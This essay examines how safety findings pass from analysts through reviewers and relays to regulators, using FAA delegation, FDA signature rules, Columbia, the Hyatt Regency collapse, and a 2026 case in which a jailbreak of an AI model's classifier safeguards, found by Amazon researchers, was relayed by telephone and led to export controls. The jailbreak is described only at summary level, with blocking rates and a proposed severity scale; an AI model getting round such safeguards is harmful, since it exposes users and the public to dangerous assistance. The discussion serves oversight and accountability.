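# Who wrote it, who checked it, who passed it on: authorship and review records behind safety assurances to regulators

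## How a safety conclusion travels from analyst to regulator

Governments regulate many technologies that can kill people when they fail, including buildings, spacecraft, reactors, aircraft and medicines. They have also recently begun to ask for safety information from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In most of these fields the regulator runs few tests of its own. Engineers or scientists at the company do the analysis, colleagues check it, a manager releases it, and somebody passes the result to an official. The official receives a safety assurance, which is a statement to an authority that a system is acceptably safe, with or without the supporting evidence. Some industries expect a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In others, the assurance may be a letter,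 a set of slides or a phone call.

An assurance rests on safety findings, which are individual results that bear on safety. A finding can be favourable, such as a part passing its test, or adverse, such as the discovery of a weakness. Every finding has an author, the person whose analysis or judgement produced it. The conclusion may pass through several people before it reaches the regulator, and the official who receives it may not know who the author was. After an accident, investigators have to trace the conclusion back through the same people, and how far they get depends on what those people wrote down.

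### Why regulators rely on conclusions they did not reach

Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, accepts that regulators are short of money and staff but thinks more money would not fix the problem. He studies the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliner designs.

To test whether an aircraft engine can withstand bird strikes, testers run it up to high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The FAA cannot destroy an unlimited number of expensive engines, so it wants each test to reproduce the worst strike possible. Somebody must therefore decide where the engine is weakest and how heavy and fast the bird should be. The FAA settled on 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft at takeoff and landing. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird makes the test easier, because at 200 knots the fan blade takes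 the largest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Airline Pilots Association doubted this explanation. Nobody can settle the dispute by reading the regulation more closely, even though it concerns only one parameter of one test on one system of the aircraft.

Judgements like these require a familiarity that comes from working on the thing being judged, which FAA staff mostly lack. So the agency uses delegated certification, in which a company's own staff, called designees, make compliance findings on the regulator's behalf. Congress first authorised a version of this in the 1920s. Downer reports that between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees under the FAA's two main branches rose by 330 percent while the agency's certification staff grew by 31 percent, increasing the ratio of designees to staff from about 3:1 to 11:1.

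A staff shortage would explain those figures just as well. The kind of work the FAA delegated is better evidence for Downer's view. A 1989 internal FAA review of work on the Boeing 747-400 found that the branches responsible for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans, while branches in older fields such as aircraft structures had delegated the least. One would expect this pattern if the FAA was short of knowledge. But people who understand the newest systems are presumably also the hardest to hire on a government salary, so the pattern does not fully separate the two explanations.

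Downer concludes that the FAA ends up assessing the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft. If he is right, it matters a good deal that the regulator knows who those people are, because an assurance given only in the company's name leaves the official with nobody to assess.

### The path, step by step

A hypothetical company makes shut-off valves for chemical plants. An analyst there tests a new model at 200 bar, and it holds. She reports the result with three qualifiers: she tested only six valves, all were new, and she did every test at room temperature.

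The analyst is the author, and her report should give her name and role, the date, the versions of the valve design and the report, and where to find the test data. It should also state the limits of the result as close to the result as possible.

A colleague on her team then checks the work by going through the test log and repeating the calculations. He is close to the project and may have helped plan the tests, so he is better placed to catch slips than to question assumptions he shares with her. His entry in the review record needs his name, the date, the version he read and what he did, since recalculating a result is a very different check from reading it through.

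Next, an independent reviewer, who had no part in producing the conclusion, checks it. She asks whether six new valves at room temperature are enough to support the claim. The record should state whether she saw the raw data or a summary, who chose her, what she asked the team to change, and whether she still disagreed at the end. Dissent is easy to lose, because the final version of a document usually doesn't show the wording that was removed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that the knowledge an overseer needs comes largely from experience inside the organisation, often through friends there, so an overseer who knows more may also be less independent.

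The approver, who has the authority to release the conclusion in the organisation's name, has probably read less of the evidence than anyone before him, which is normal. He decides whether the company will stand behind the report, and he can do so honestly without being able to repeat the analysis. He should record his name and office, the version he approved, the reviews he was given, any conditions he set, and his reasons if he overruled someone.

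If the company sends the report itself to the regulator, the official can read what the analyst wrote. If someone instead describes the conclusion in a meeting or over the telephone, that is a relay, the passing of a conclusion by someone who did not produce it. The company should record who told whom, when, by what channel and from which version of the report, and should send the document afterwards. In some fields, the law governs what companies tell regulators. For example, operators of US nuclear plants must give their regulator complete and accurate information.

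In the last step, the regulator keeps a file of what people told it, who they were, and why it decided as it did. An official who takes a call about the valve should write down the caller's name, whether the caller did the analysis, any limits the caller mentioned, what the official asked, and any disagreement among the regulator's staff. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has rules on recording calls and decisions. A file with too little detail does harm even when the decision was right, because the next official cannot tell what the decision depended on.

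Together, these entries make up the review trail, the dated record of who wrote, checked, changed, disputed and approved a conclusion. Small firms will merge some of the steps, which may be reasonable, but the trail should then show that one person did two jobs.

### What a signature means

People usually mark a step on this path with a sign-off, which records that a named person accepts a specific responsibility for a document. The sign-off often doesn't state what that responsibility is, so four signatures on the valve report could mean four different things.

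| Meaning | What the signer accepts | What the signer may not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorship | This is my analysis | How others will use it |
| Review | I examined it and found it acceptable | Anything outside what I examined |
| Approval | It may go out in the organisation's name | Whether the calculations are right |
| Receipt | It reached my desk | What is in it |

Receipt causes the most confusion, particularly on a concurrence sheet, the routing form that several people sign before a document goes out. The signatures look the same whether the signers studied the analysis or only passed it on. A reader described a similar problem to BioPharm International, a trade publication. Documents at the reader's company often listed up to ten reviewers, with names and titles, and an auditor objected that nothing defined what each was responsible for reviewing.

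US medicines regulation addresses part of the problem in section 11.50 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, requires a signed electronic record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must appear on any human-readable screen display or printout of the record.

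The agency explained its reasons in FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the notice that brought in the rule, where it answered comments from industry one at a time. On paper, it observed, phrases such as "approved by" or "performed by" generally make the meaning of a signature plain. A password typed into a computer leaves no such phrase behind. Several of its other answers bear directly on tracing a conclusion to a person:

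- A supervisor may add a signature to endorse a subordinate's work. Removing the subordinate's signature and substituting the supervisor's own is, in FDA's view, falsification.
- Someone who signs on behalf of a colleague signs their own name and notes the fact, as in "X for Y".
- Electronic signatures belong to individual human beings. A corporate seal does not count as one.
- Anyone who revises a record must leave the original entries legible.

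The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) calls for computer-generated audit trails, with a time stamp for every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. An investigator can use such a trail to see, for example, that a qualifier in Tuesday's version had been removed by Thursday.

FDA said the rule was meant to document who signed, when, and what the signature meant. When one commenter complained that it would not guard against inaccurate entries, the agency agreed that this was not its purpose. It also said that a brief indication of the signature's meaning is enough. Ten people could therefore each sign with the word "review" and comply with section 11.50, and the auditor's objection would stand. The rule distinguishes a reviewer from an author but does not require a record of what the reviewer looked at.

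### The problem of many hands

Suppose a valve bursts at a plant in a cold climate. Everyone who handled the safety conclusion may be able to defend their part truthfully. The analyst wrote "room temperature" in her report, her colleague's arithmetic was correct, the approver relied on the reviewer, the person who telephoned the regulator repeated what he had heard, and the official believed the company.

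This is the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it for government: because many officials contribute to a decision in many different ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. This is a weaker claim than the one people often make, that when many contribute, no one person can be held responsible for the result. Thompson's later essay calls the task "difficult even in principle", and much of it argues that individual responsibility extends further than organisations like to admit.

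Under Thompson's test, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying the test mostly means rejecting bad excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would excuse each person involved in turn, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake to be responsible; it is enough that he should have known mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. There may be no single culprit for a plant explosion, but there may well be one for the failure to tell the regulator about the temperature limit, provided there is a review trail to consult.

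Even so, he thinks the method has limits. After a large disaster, the sum of individual faults can still fall short of the harm. His remedy is to give specific people the job of watching how the organisation itself works and correcting it. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined responsibilities. He is writing about overseers rather than signatories, but the need for defined responsibilities applies to both, because adding a reviewer with an undefined task makes the problem worse.

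### What relays lose

Before the accident, the analyst tells her team leader that the valve holds at 200 bar and mentions the three qualifiers. The team leader tells the head of safety, who tells the company's liaison with the regulator. The liaison calls a case officer, who briefs the official with the power to decide. Four people relay the conclusion between the analyst and the official.

If each relay keeps a given qualifier with probability 0.8, independently of everything else, the qualifier has a 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, chance of surviving all four relays. The 0.8 is made up, though it describes fairly careful people. The chance that all three qualifiers survive is 0.41³, or about 0.07. About one time in five, the official hears none of them, only that the valve holds at 200 bar. For a single qualifier to have a 90 percent chance of arriving, each relay would have to keep it about 97 percent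 of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in several ways. Qualifiers in the same sentence tend to be kept or dropped together. If all three always were, the chance of all arriving would rise from 0.07 to 0.41, but the chance of none arriving would rise from about 0.21 to 0.59. Some qualifiers are also less welcome than others. Suppose half are harmless and always get through, while the other half are awkward and each relay keeps each awkward one with probability 0.6. The average per relay is still 0.8, and overall survival rises to about 0.56, but an awkward qualifier arrives only 13 percent of the time. People at the same company under the same deadline will probably find the same qualifiers awkward, and those may be the ones the regulator most needs.

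The calculation also doesn't account for listeners who ask questions, such as "at what temperature?", or for written records. If the summary comes with the analyst's report, the official can still find a qualifier that the team leader dropped. Attaching the report probably helps more than training everybody to summarise better.

In January 2003, while NASA's space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, Boeing engineers analysed the damage it might have suffered when a piece of foam struck it during launch. Their slides suggested that the foam had probably done no harm. Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of data, told The New York Times (2003) that data in the same slides undercut this conclusion, because the foam was 640 times as large as anything NASA had tested. A careful reader could have seen how uncertain the research was. Tufte said managers were getting only a filtered version of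 the executive summaries, "like a double filtering". Columbia broke up on its return and its crew of seven died. Tufte knew this when he judged the slides, and hindsight makes the warning easier to spot. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also listed among the causes organisational barriers that kept critical safety information from getting through and stifled professional differences of opinion, along with an informal chain of command that worked outside the organisation's rules.

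For any safety assurance, a reader can ask whether the conclusion is traceable to a person who knew the evidence and whether its limits arrived with it. If the valve analyst signs a letter that omits the temperature, the official can trace the conclusion to her but doesn't learn the limit. An unsigned report with all three qualifiers gives the official the limits but nobody to call with a question about cold weather. If the liaison passes the conclusion on by telephone, the official may get neither the analyst's name nor her qualifiers.

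## Claude Fable 5: a safety finding relayed by telephone, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two AI models that the frontier developer Anthropic had released three days earlier. The company had taken both offline by that night. Researchers at Amazon had written up a way around one model's safeguards, and their finding reached the cabinet at least partly by telephone, through people who had not done the research. Most of the public account of those calls comes from officials and company insiders who spoke to journalists anonymously. Much of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, a party to the dispute.

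Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was intended for the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around such safeguards. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so its assurance that Fable 5 was safe to release depended heavily on the safeguards.

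Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company says it made clear at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible.

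In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company also said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government did not object. Nobody can tell from the lack of an objection which official considered the safeguards, or whether any did.

### From the researchers to the Treasury Secretary

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the finding was first passed on. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while stress-testing Fable in the week of its release. They documented it as a way to reach information that could help a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. So far the finding was in writing, the people who wrote it knew the evidence first-hand, and it had gone to the company that could fix the problem.

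On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the vulnerability to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks that used it might threaten the financial system. Jassy was relaying his researchers' work, and on this account neither he nor Bessent had tested the model.

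According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by GeekWire, Jassy told Bessent and others that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could be used in cyberattacks. Herrera and Nolan's sources add that he stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. The government went on to restrict one company's models. Jassy's qualifier may have been lost as the finding was passed on, or officials may have heard it and disagreed. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Without a note of the call, an outsider cannot tell whether the qualifier was lost or rejected.

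Sources also differ on why Jassy raised the subject. Herrera and Nolan's two sources, both familiar with Amazon, suggest he did so almost by accident. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. If officials had asked Amazon, a large cloud provider, the exchange would look more like a consultation with an expert. Amazon has declined to share the details.

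### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

By Friday morning, less than a day after Jassy's call, senior officials had met to discuss the model. They included Bessent, who joined remotely, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, and that officials felt they had "proof". The NSA is the first body on the government's side of the chain with obvious expertise in the subject. But its opinion reached the public through a White House official, and Politico does not report who at the agency reviewed the findings, how long they spent, or whether they had the researchers' report or only a description of it.

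Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. He argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a broad jailbreak. He asked for more time and information, and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

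A US official told Axios that Lutnick also telephoned Amodei, at President Trump's direction, to warn him that a letter was coming (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic says it arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 pm.

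According to the same US official, Amodei realised that the order meant taking the models down and called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is right, the written order restricted access by foreigners, but Lutnick confirmed by telephone that its actual purpose was a complete withdrawal.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. Press accounts of the letter seem to conflict at first. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, carried by News Times, 2026). Reuters reported that he noted a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries could use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted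 to foreign military intelligence*, published by Dawn, 2026).

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, helps reconcile them. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Anthropic likewise complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Lutnick's signature was an approval, and it gave Anthropic nobody to ask about the technical assessment.

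### Where the accounts conflict

| Point in dispute | One account | Another account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did officials hold the written report? | Axios: Amazon called on Thursday night to share a report | Anthropic: the government had given it only "verbal evidence" |
| When did the 90-minute deadline start? | Axios, from an Anthropic source: with a call at 1 pm, before the letter | The Decoder: with the letter, at about 5:20 pm |
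| Did officials first ask for a voluntary withdrawal? | A senior White House official, to Politico: they begged for hours | A person close to Anthropic, to Politico: there was only a deadline |
| How many other companies called? | Axios: at least five | Reuters: Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns, with no number |

The two accounts of the written report can both be true, because Axios describes what Amazon gave the government and Anthropic describes what it received from the government. Officials could have had the report, shown it to the NSA and then described it to Amodei over the telephone. Anthropic said that evening that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, so both sides may well have had the same document on Friday without Anthropic knowing whether it was the right one. It is unclear from the press accounts which officials read the report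 before the decision.

The deadline is easier to judge. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* summarizes reporting by other outlets. If the 90 minutes started with the letter, they ended at about 6:50 pm, some three hours before the models went offline. If they started at 1 pm, they ended at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. The 1 pm start comes from Anthropic's side, but it fits better with the time Amodei reportedly joined the calls and with Herrera and Nolan, who place the deadline before the controls and describe a flurry of calls after it.

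That timing bears on the dispute about begging. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken to Anthropic for hours early on Friday, but the company's side says the first request for Amodei came at about noon. Even in the company's version, more than four hours passed between the 1 pm call and the letter, enough time for a long attempt at persuasion. One side may also remember a demand with a deadline as a request. Neither side has released notes showing the words used.

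The figure of five callers comes from Axios, and The Decoder's headline repeats it. Reuters, in a report The Straits Times ran as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, relied on one person for its vaguer version. Three people familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that Amazon was not alone, so some other companies probably did call. Whether they had tested Fable themselves matters more, because five separate tests would be strong corroboration, while five executives repeating what they had heard about Amazon's test would add almost nothing to it.

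### The case for Anthropic's reading

Anthropic objects both to the evidence and to how the government presented it. Anthropic says officials demanded that it withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people, described a jailbreak orally, and then sent a letter without details. A company that does not know for certain which fault officials mean cannot easily fix it or show that they have misread the evidence, and the 90-minute deadline left little time to do either.

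The company also argued that the finding was minor. It said the report described a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, that standard would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She judged that the researchers had used the model for ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, so she was not a reviewer both sides had agreed on. Other security specialists protested in an open letter that weekend, arguing that other leading models had the same issue. The first signatory was Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer.

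Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed paperwork to list its shares. Its large financial stake is a reason to want independent confirmation of its technical claims, although it does not make them wrong.

### The case for the administration's reading

Officials had reasons to treat even a narrow jailbreak as serious. Anthropic had spent months telling them that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and they had heard Amodei compare the dangers of its technology to a nuclear bomb. Fable was built on the same model. Because so much depended on its safeguards, a demonstrated jailbreak was important evidence that they could be bypassed, whatever the first attempt produced.

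White House officials had also stopped trusting Anthropic. A Washington Post report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product*, described a dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations. Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access and, according to officials, took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld that company's name and said it quickly revoked the company's access. Before Amazon's call, officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA were already pushing for export controls, while others in the administration urged caution.

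On this reading, officials already had many concerns before the telephone call, which weakens the claim that one executive's remark brought down a product. It is also unclear how much the technical finding contributed, since officials who already wanted controls might have acted on a weaker finding.

Semafor reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group of already using the same jailbreak. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* notes that the evidence for this suspicion remained unclear. Anthropic said White House officials had never raised the suspicion in their conversations. If officials did have such evidence, it would make their urgency much easier to understand and might also explain their reluctance to share details.

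A telephone call is also faster than a written report. Jassy's warning reached Bessent on Thursday, and the models were offline on Friday night. The written review that followed took more than two weeks. If the fears had been justified, that would have been a long time to leave a dangerous product on sale. A regulator that always waited for a full report to be checked several times would sometimes act too late.

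This is a good argument for making the call, but it hardly justifies not sending the report as well. Amazon's researchers had documented their finding before Jassy spoke to the White House, so sending the document would have taken minutes. Officials could have told Anthropic just as quickly which report they were relying on, unless they had classified evidence to protect.

### What officials said later

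Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Representative Liccardo's office released the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and to identify who had helped prepare them. They also asked when and through what channel the government had first told the developer of its concerns, and whether the developer had received the factual basis for those concerns and a chance to fix the problem. A complete regulator's record would contain nearly all of this information. The members requested a reply by 26 June.

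Jeffrey Kessler gave a partial public answer at a hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, which S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July. Kessler is the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. According to Politico's senior White House official, he had been on some of the calls with Amodei. Asked about Amazon, Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

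When members pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he replied that another part of the department handled assessments, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

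Kessler's denial is compatible with most of the press accounts. The call could have determined when the government acted while an older assessment supplied the reason, and the security agencies had been arguing for controls for some time. A US official similarly told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. Neither man is reported to have said when the tests took place. If CAISI or the NSA finished testing Fable before 5:21 pm on Friday, the order was based on the government's own finding about the jailbreak. If most of the testing came later, the order when issued was based mainly on Amazon's finding, the NSA's quick opinion of it and the administration's existing view of Mythos.

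### The joint review and the lifting of the controls

By Sunday 14 June senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. The first talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Over the following two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon. People who could examine the evidence were now speaking directly to one another. One source told Axios that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went line by line with government specialists through how the models behaved under stress. The same source said that Amodei never stepped aside.

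The most detailed published results are in Anthropic's post of 30 June. The company reported that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified according to Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried that task on eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all eight could produce the same demonstration.

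Anthropic calls this "our testing", so the comparison is the company's own work, though others took part in the review during which it was done. If accurate, it is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence about what else the same jailbreak might have produced. Anthropic responds that it set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the harmful ones. It says Amazon's jailbreak fell within that margin and exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

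Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give too little detail to help an attacker. Anthropic does not state in the post how many attempts it made or how much they varied. Those details matter because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring might catch somebody who keeps trying, so this calculation only illustrates why the rate should be reported with its test conditions. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

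Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This time the relay ran in the opposite direction, with a company passing on a government body's favourable finding. The post quotes no CAISI report. A US official gave Axios a less favourable account, saying that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient and prompted further fixes. Both accounts could be true, since testers can think a safeguard strong and still want it stronger, but they give different impressions of what CAISI thought.

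Lutnick withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June he sent a letter allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he cited significant progress and an evaluation of the risk that the models might reach the wrong hands. His second letter, dated 30 June, lifted the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that he sent this letter to Brown, although he had addressed the order of 12 June to Amodei. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July.

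Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*). The US official who spoke to Axios said various agency heads had approved the changes one after another. Neither statement makes clear what each agency head had read, or whether approval meant the agency had tested the safeguards or simply had no objection.

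### A shared scale for severity

Part of the trouble on 12 June was that the two sides had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Amodei called it narrow, officials said they had proof of a danger, and neither could point to an agreed threshold for action. Anthropic has proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The June version would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

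| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It would significantly speed up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled effort and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

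Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real attack. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain. The company's post does not score the finding on any of the four. Doing so would have been a useful first test of the scale, particularly if Amazon and CAISI had scored it separately.

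A scale like this could make telephone warnings safer. "Low on capability gain, high on discoverability" is short enough for several people to relay accurately, and an official would learn more from it than from the word "jailbreak". The scale could also prompt the listener to ask about a criterion the caller had left out. The scores would still depend on somebody's judgement, and a developer has an obvious interest in low ones. Anthropic does not specify in the June proposal who assigns the scores, who checks them, or what happens when a developer and a government disagree.

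Alongside the scale, Anthropic promised to notify government counterparts quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks for review. The promises are voluntary and separate from the laws that require some written reports from AI developers. They cover what Anthropic tells the government, so they would not oblige officials who hear of a jailbreak from somebody else to show Anthropic the evidence.

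## Approval by telephone: the Hyatt Regency walkways and the Challenger launch

The calls about Fable 5 are hard to reconstruct because most people who described them did so anonymously. Two American disasters of the 1980s are much better documented. Before each, engineers and managers dealt with a safety question partly by telephone, and they later testified about it by name before a public body.

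In Kansas City, a steel fabricator wanted a structural engineer to agree to a design change, and the engineer later assured the architects that the result was safe. In Florida, a contractor advised NASA, which was both its customer and the authority that decided whether to launch. Neither conversation was with an outside regulator. Customers often want a particular answer, so they may have put more pressure on the people giving it than a regulator would. But like regulators, the architects and the launch officials had to rely on other people's conclusions, and they could not ask about an objection they had never heard of. Regulators also take assurances by telephone, as the US nuclear regulator did in a 2001 teleconference about the Davis-Besse reactor.

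### One rod becomes two

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, which had been open for about a year. By the later count, 114 people died. At the mayor's request, the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated the cause. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) reports the laboratory's findings.

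The second-floor and fourth-floor walkways crossed the lobby one above the other. Each rested on hollow steel box beams, which hung from the roof on steel rods. In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the roof, through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam, and a nut and washer held up each beam from below. In early 1979 the fabricator, Havens Steel, drew two shorter rods instead. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The other hung from that beam, four inches further in, and held up the second-floor walkway.

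Suppose each walkway puts a load P on each hanging point. With one continuous rod, the nuts under the second-floor and fourth-floor beams each support P, and the rod above the fourth-floor beam carries both loads, or 2P.

With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the upper beam. The nut under the fourth-floor beam must now support that floor's load and the load from below, P + P = 2P. The upper rod still carries 2P, as before, so somebody who checked only the rods or the total weight would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and holds the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands have to hold two people.

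Marshall and colleagues put P at about 20.3 kips for design (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). They built copies of the connection and loaded them until they failed. A connection should have a margin above its design load, and the smallest safety factor the investigators thought applicable was 1.67.

| Each fourth-floor connection | One rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
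| Strength expected under the building code | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Average strength estimated from tests | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Estimated strength as a share of expected | 60 percent | 27 percent |

The connection was therefore too weak to meet the code even before anyone changed the rods, and the change left it barely able to hold up an empty walkway. At the most heavily loaded connection, the weight of the structure alone was about 18.9 kips, slightly more than the connection's estimated strength of 18.2. The people on the walkways, at most about 63, added no more than 2.5 kips. With continuous rods, the load would have been roughly half as large, and Marshall and colleagues conclude that the connections would have held that evening. A later engineering paper, *Hyatt‐Regency Walkway Collapse*, reported simple tests on replicas that generally agreed with the Bureau's conclusions.

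### The call and the stamp

Two structural engineers at G.C.E. International were in charge of the design. Daniel Duncan ran the project from day to day, and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, supervised him and put his professional seal on the drawings. Neither G.C.E. nor the fabricator, Havens, designed the connection that failed, though both had people who could have done the calculation. Duncan testified that he meant Havens to design it, which was a common arrangement, but Havens thought from the drawings that G.C.E. had already done it. Duncan's preliminary sketches had shown loads for the connection, but the final drawings left some of that information out, as the Missouri Court of Appeals noted in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988).

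The switch to two rods gave the engineers another chance to notice the problem. Havens later testified that it had telephoned G.C.E. and obtained approval for the change. G.C.E. denied receiving any such call. The Bureau's investigators wanted any change orders for the walkways and the original structural calculations, but the mayor's office could not obtain either. A short letter from Havens confirming the call would have settled whether it took place. It might also have led somebody at G.C.E. to sketch the new arrangement and see where the load went.

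The dispute over the call matters less because the change also reached G.C.E. on paper. Havens prepared shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which a fabricator makes the parts, between 7 January and 9 February 1979. They showed the change to two rods, which doubled the load, and carried review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect, so all three firms had apparently reviewed it.

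The review behind G.C.E.'s stamp became known only after the collapse. Rechtien (2014), an engineer and lawyer writing for other structural engineers, says in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that a technician had checked the drawings for sizes and materials. Neither Duncan nor Gillum reviewed them. The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like this one, where a single failure could bring down the whole structure. A technician could check sizes and materials correctly without having any reason to ask about the load. Anyone outside the firm would have read the stamp as the engineer's opinion of the design.

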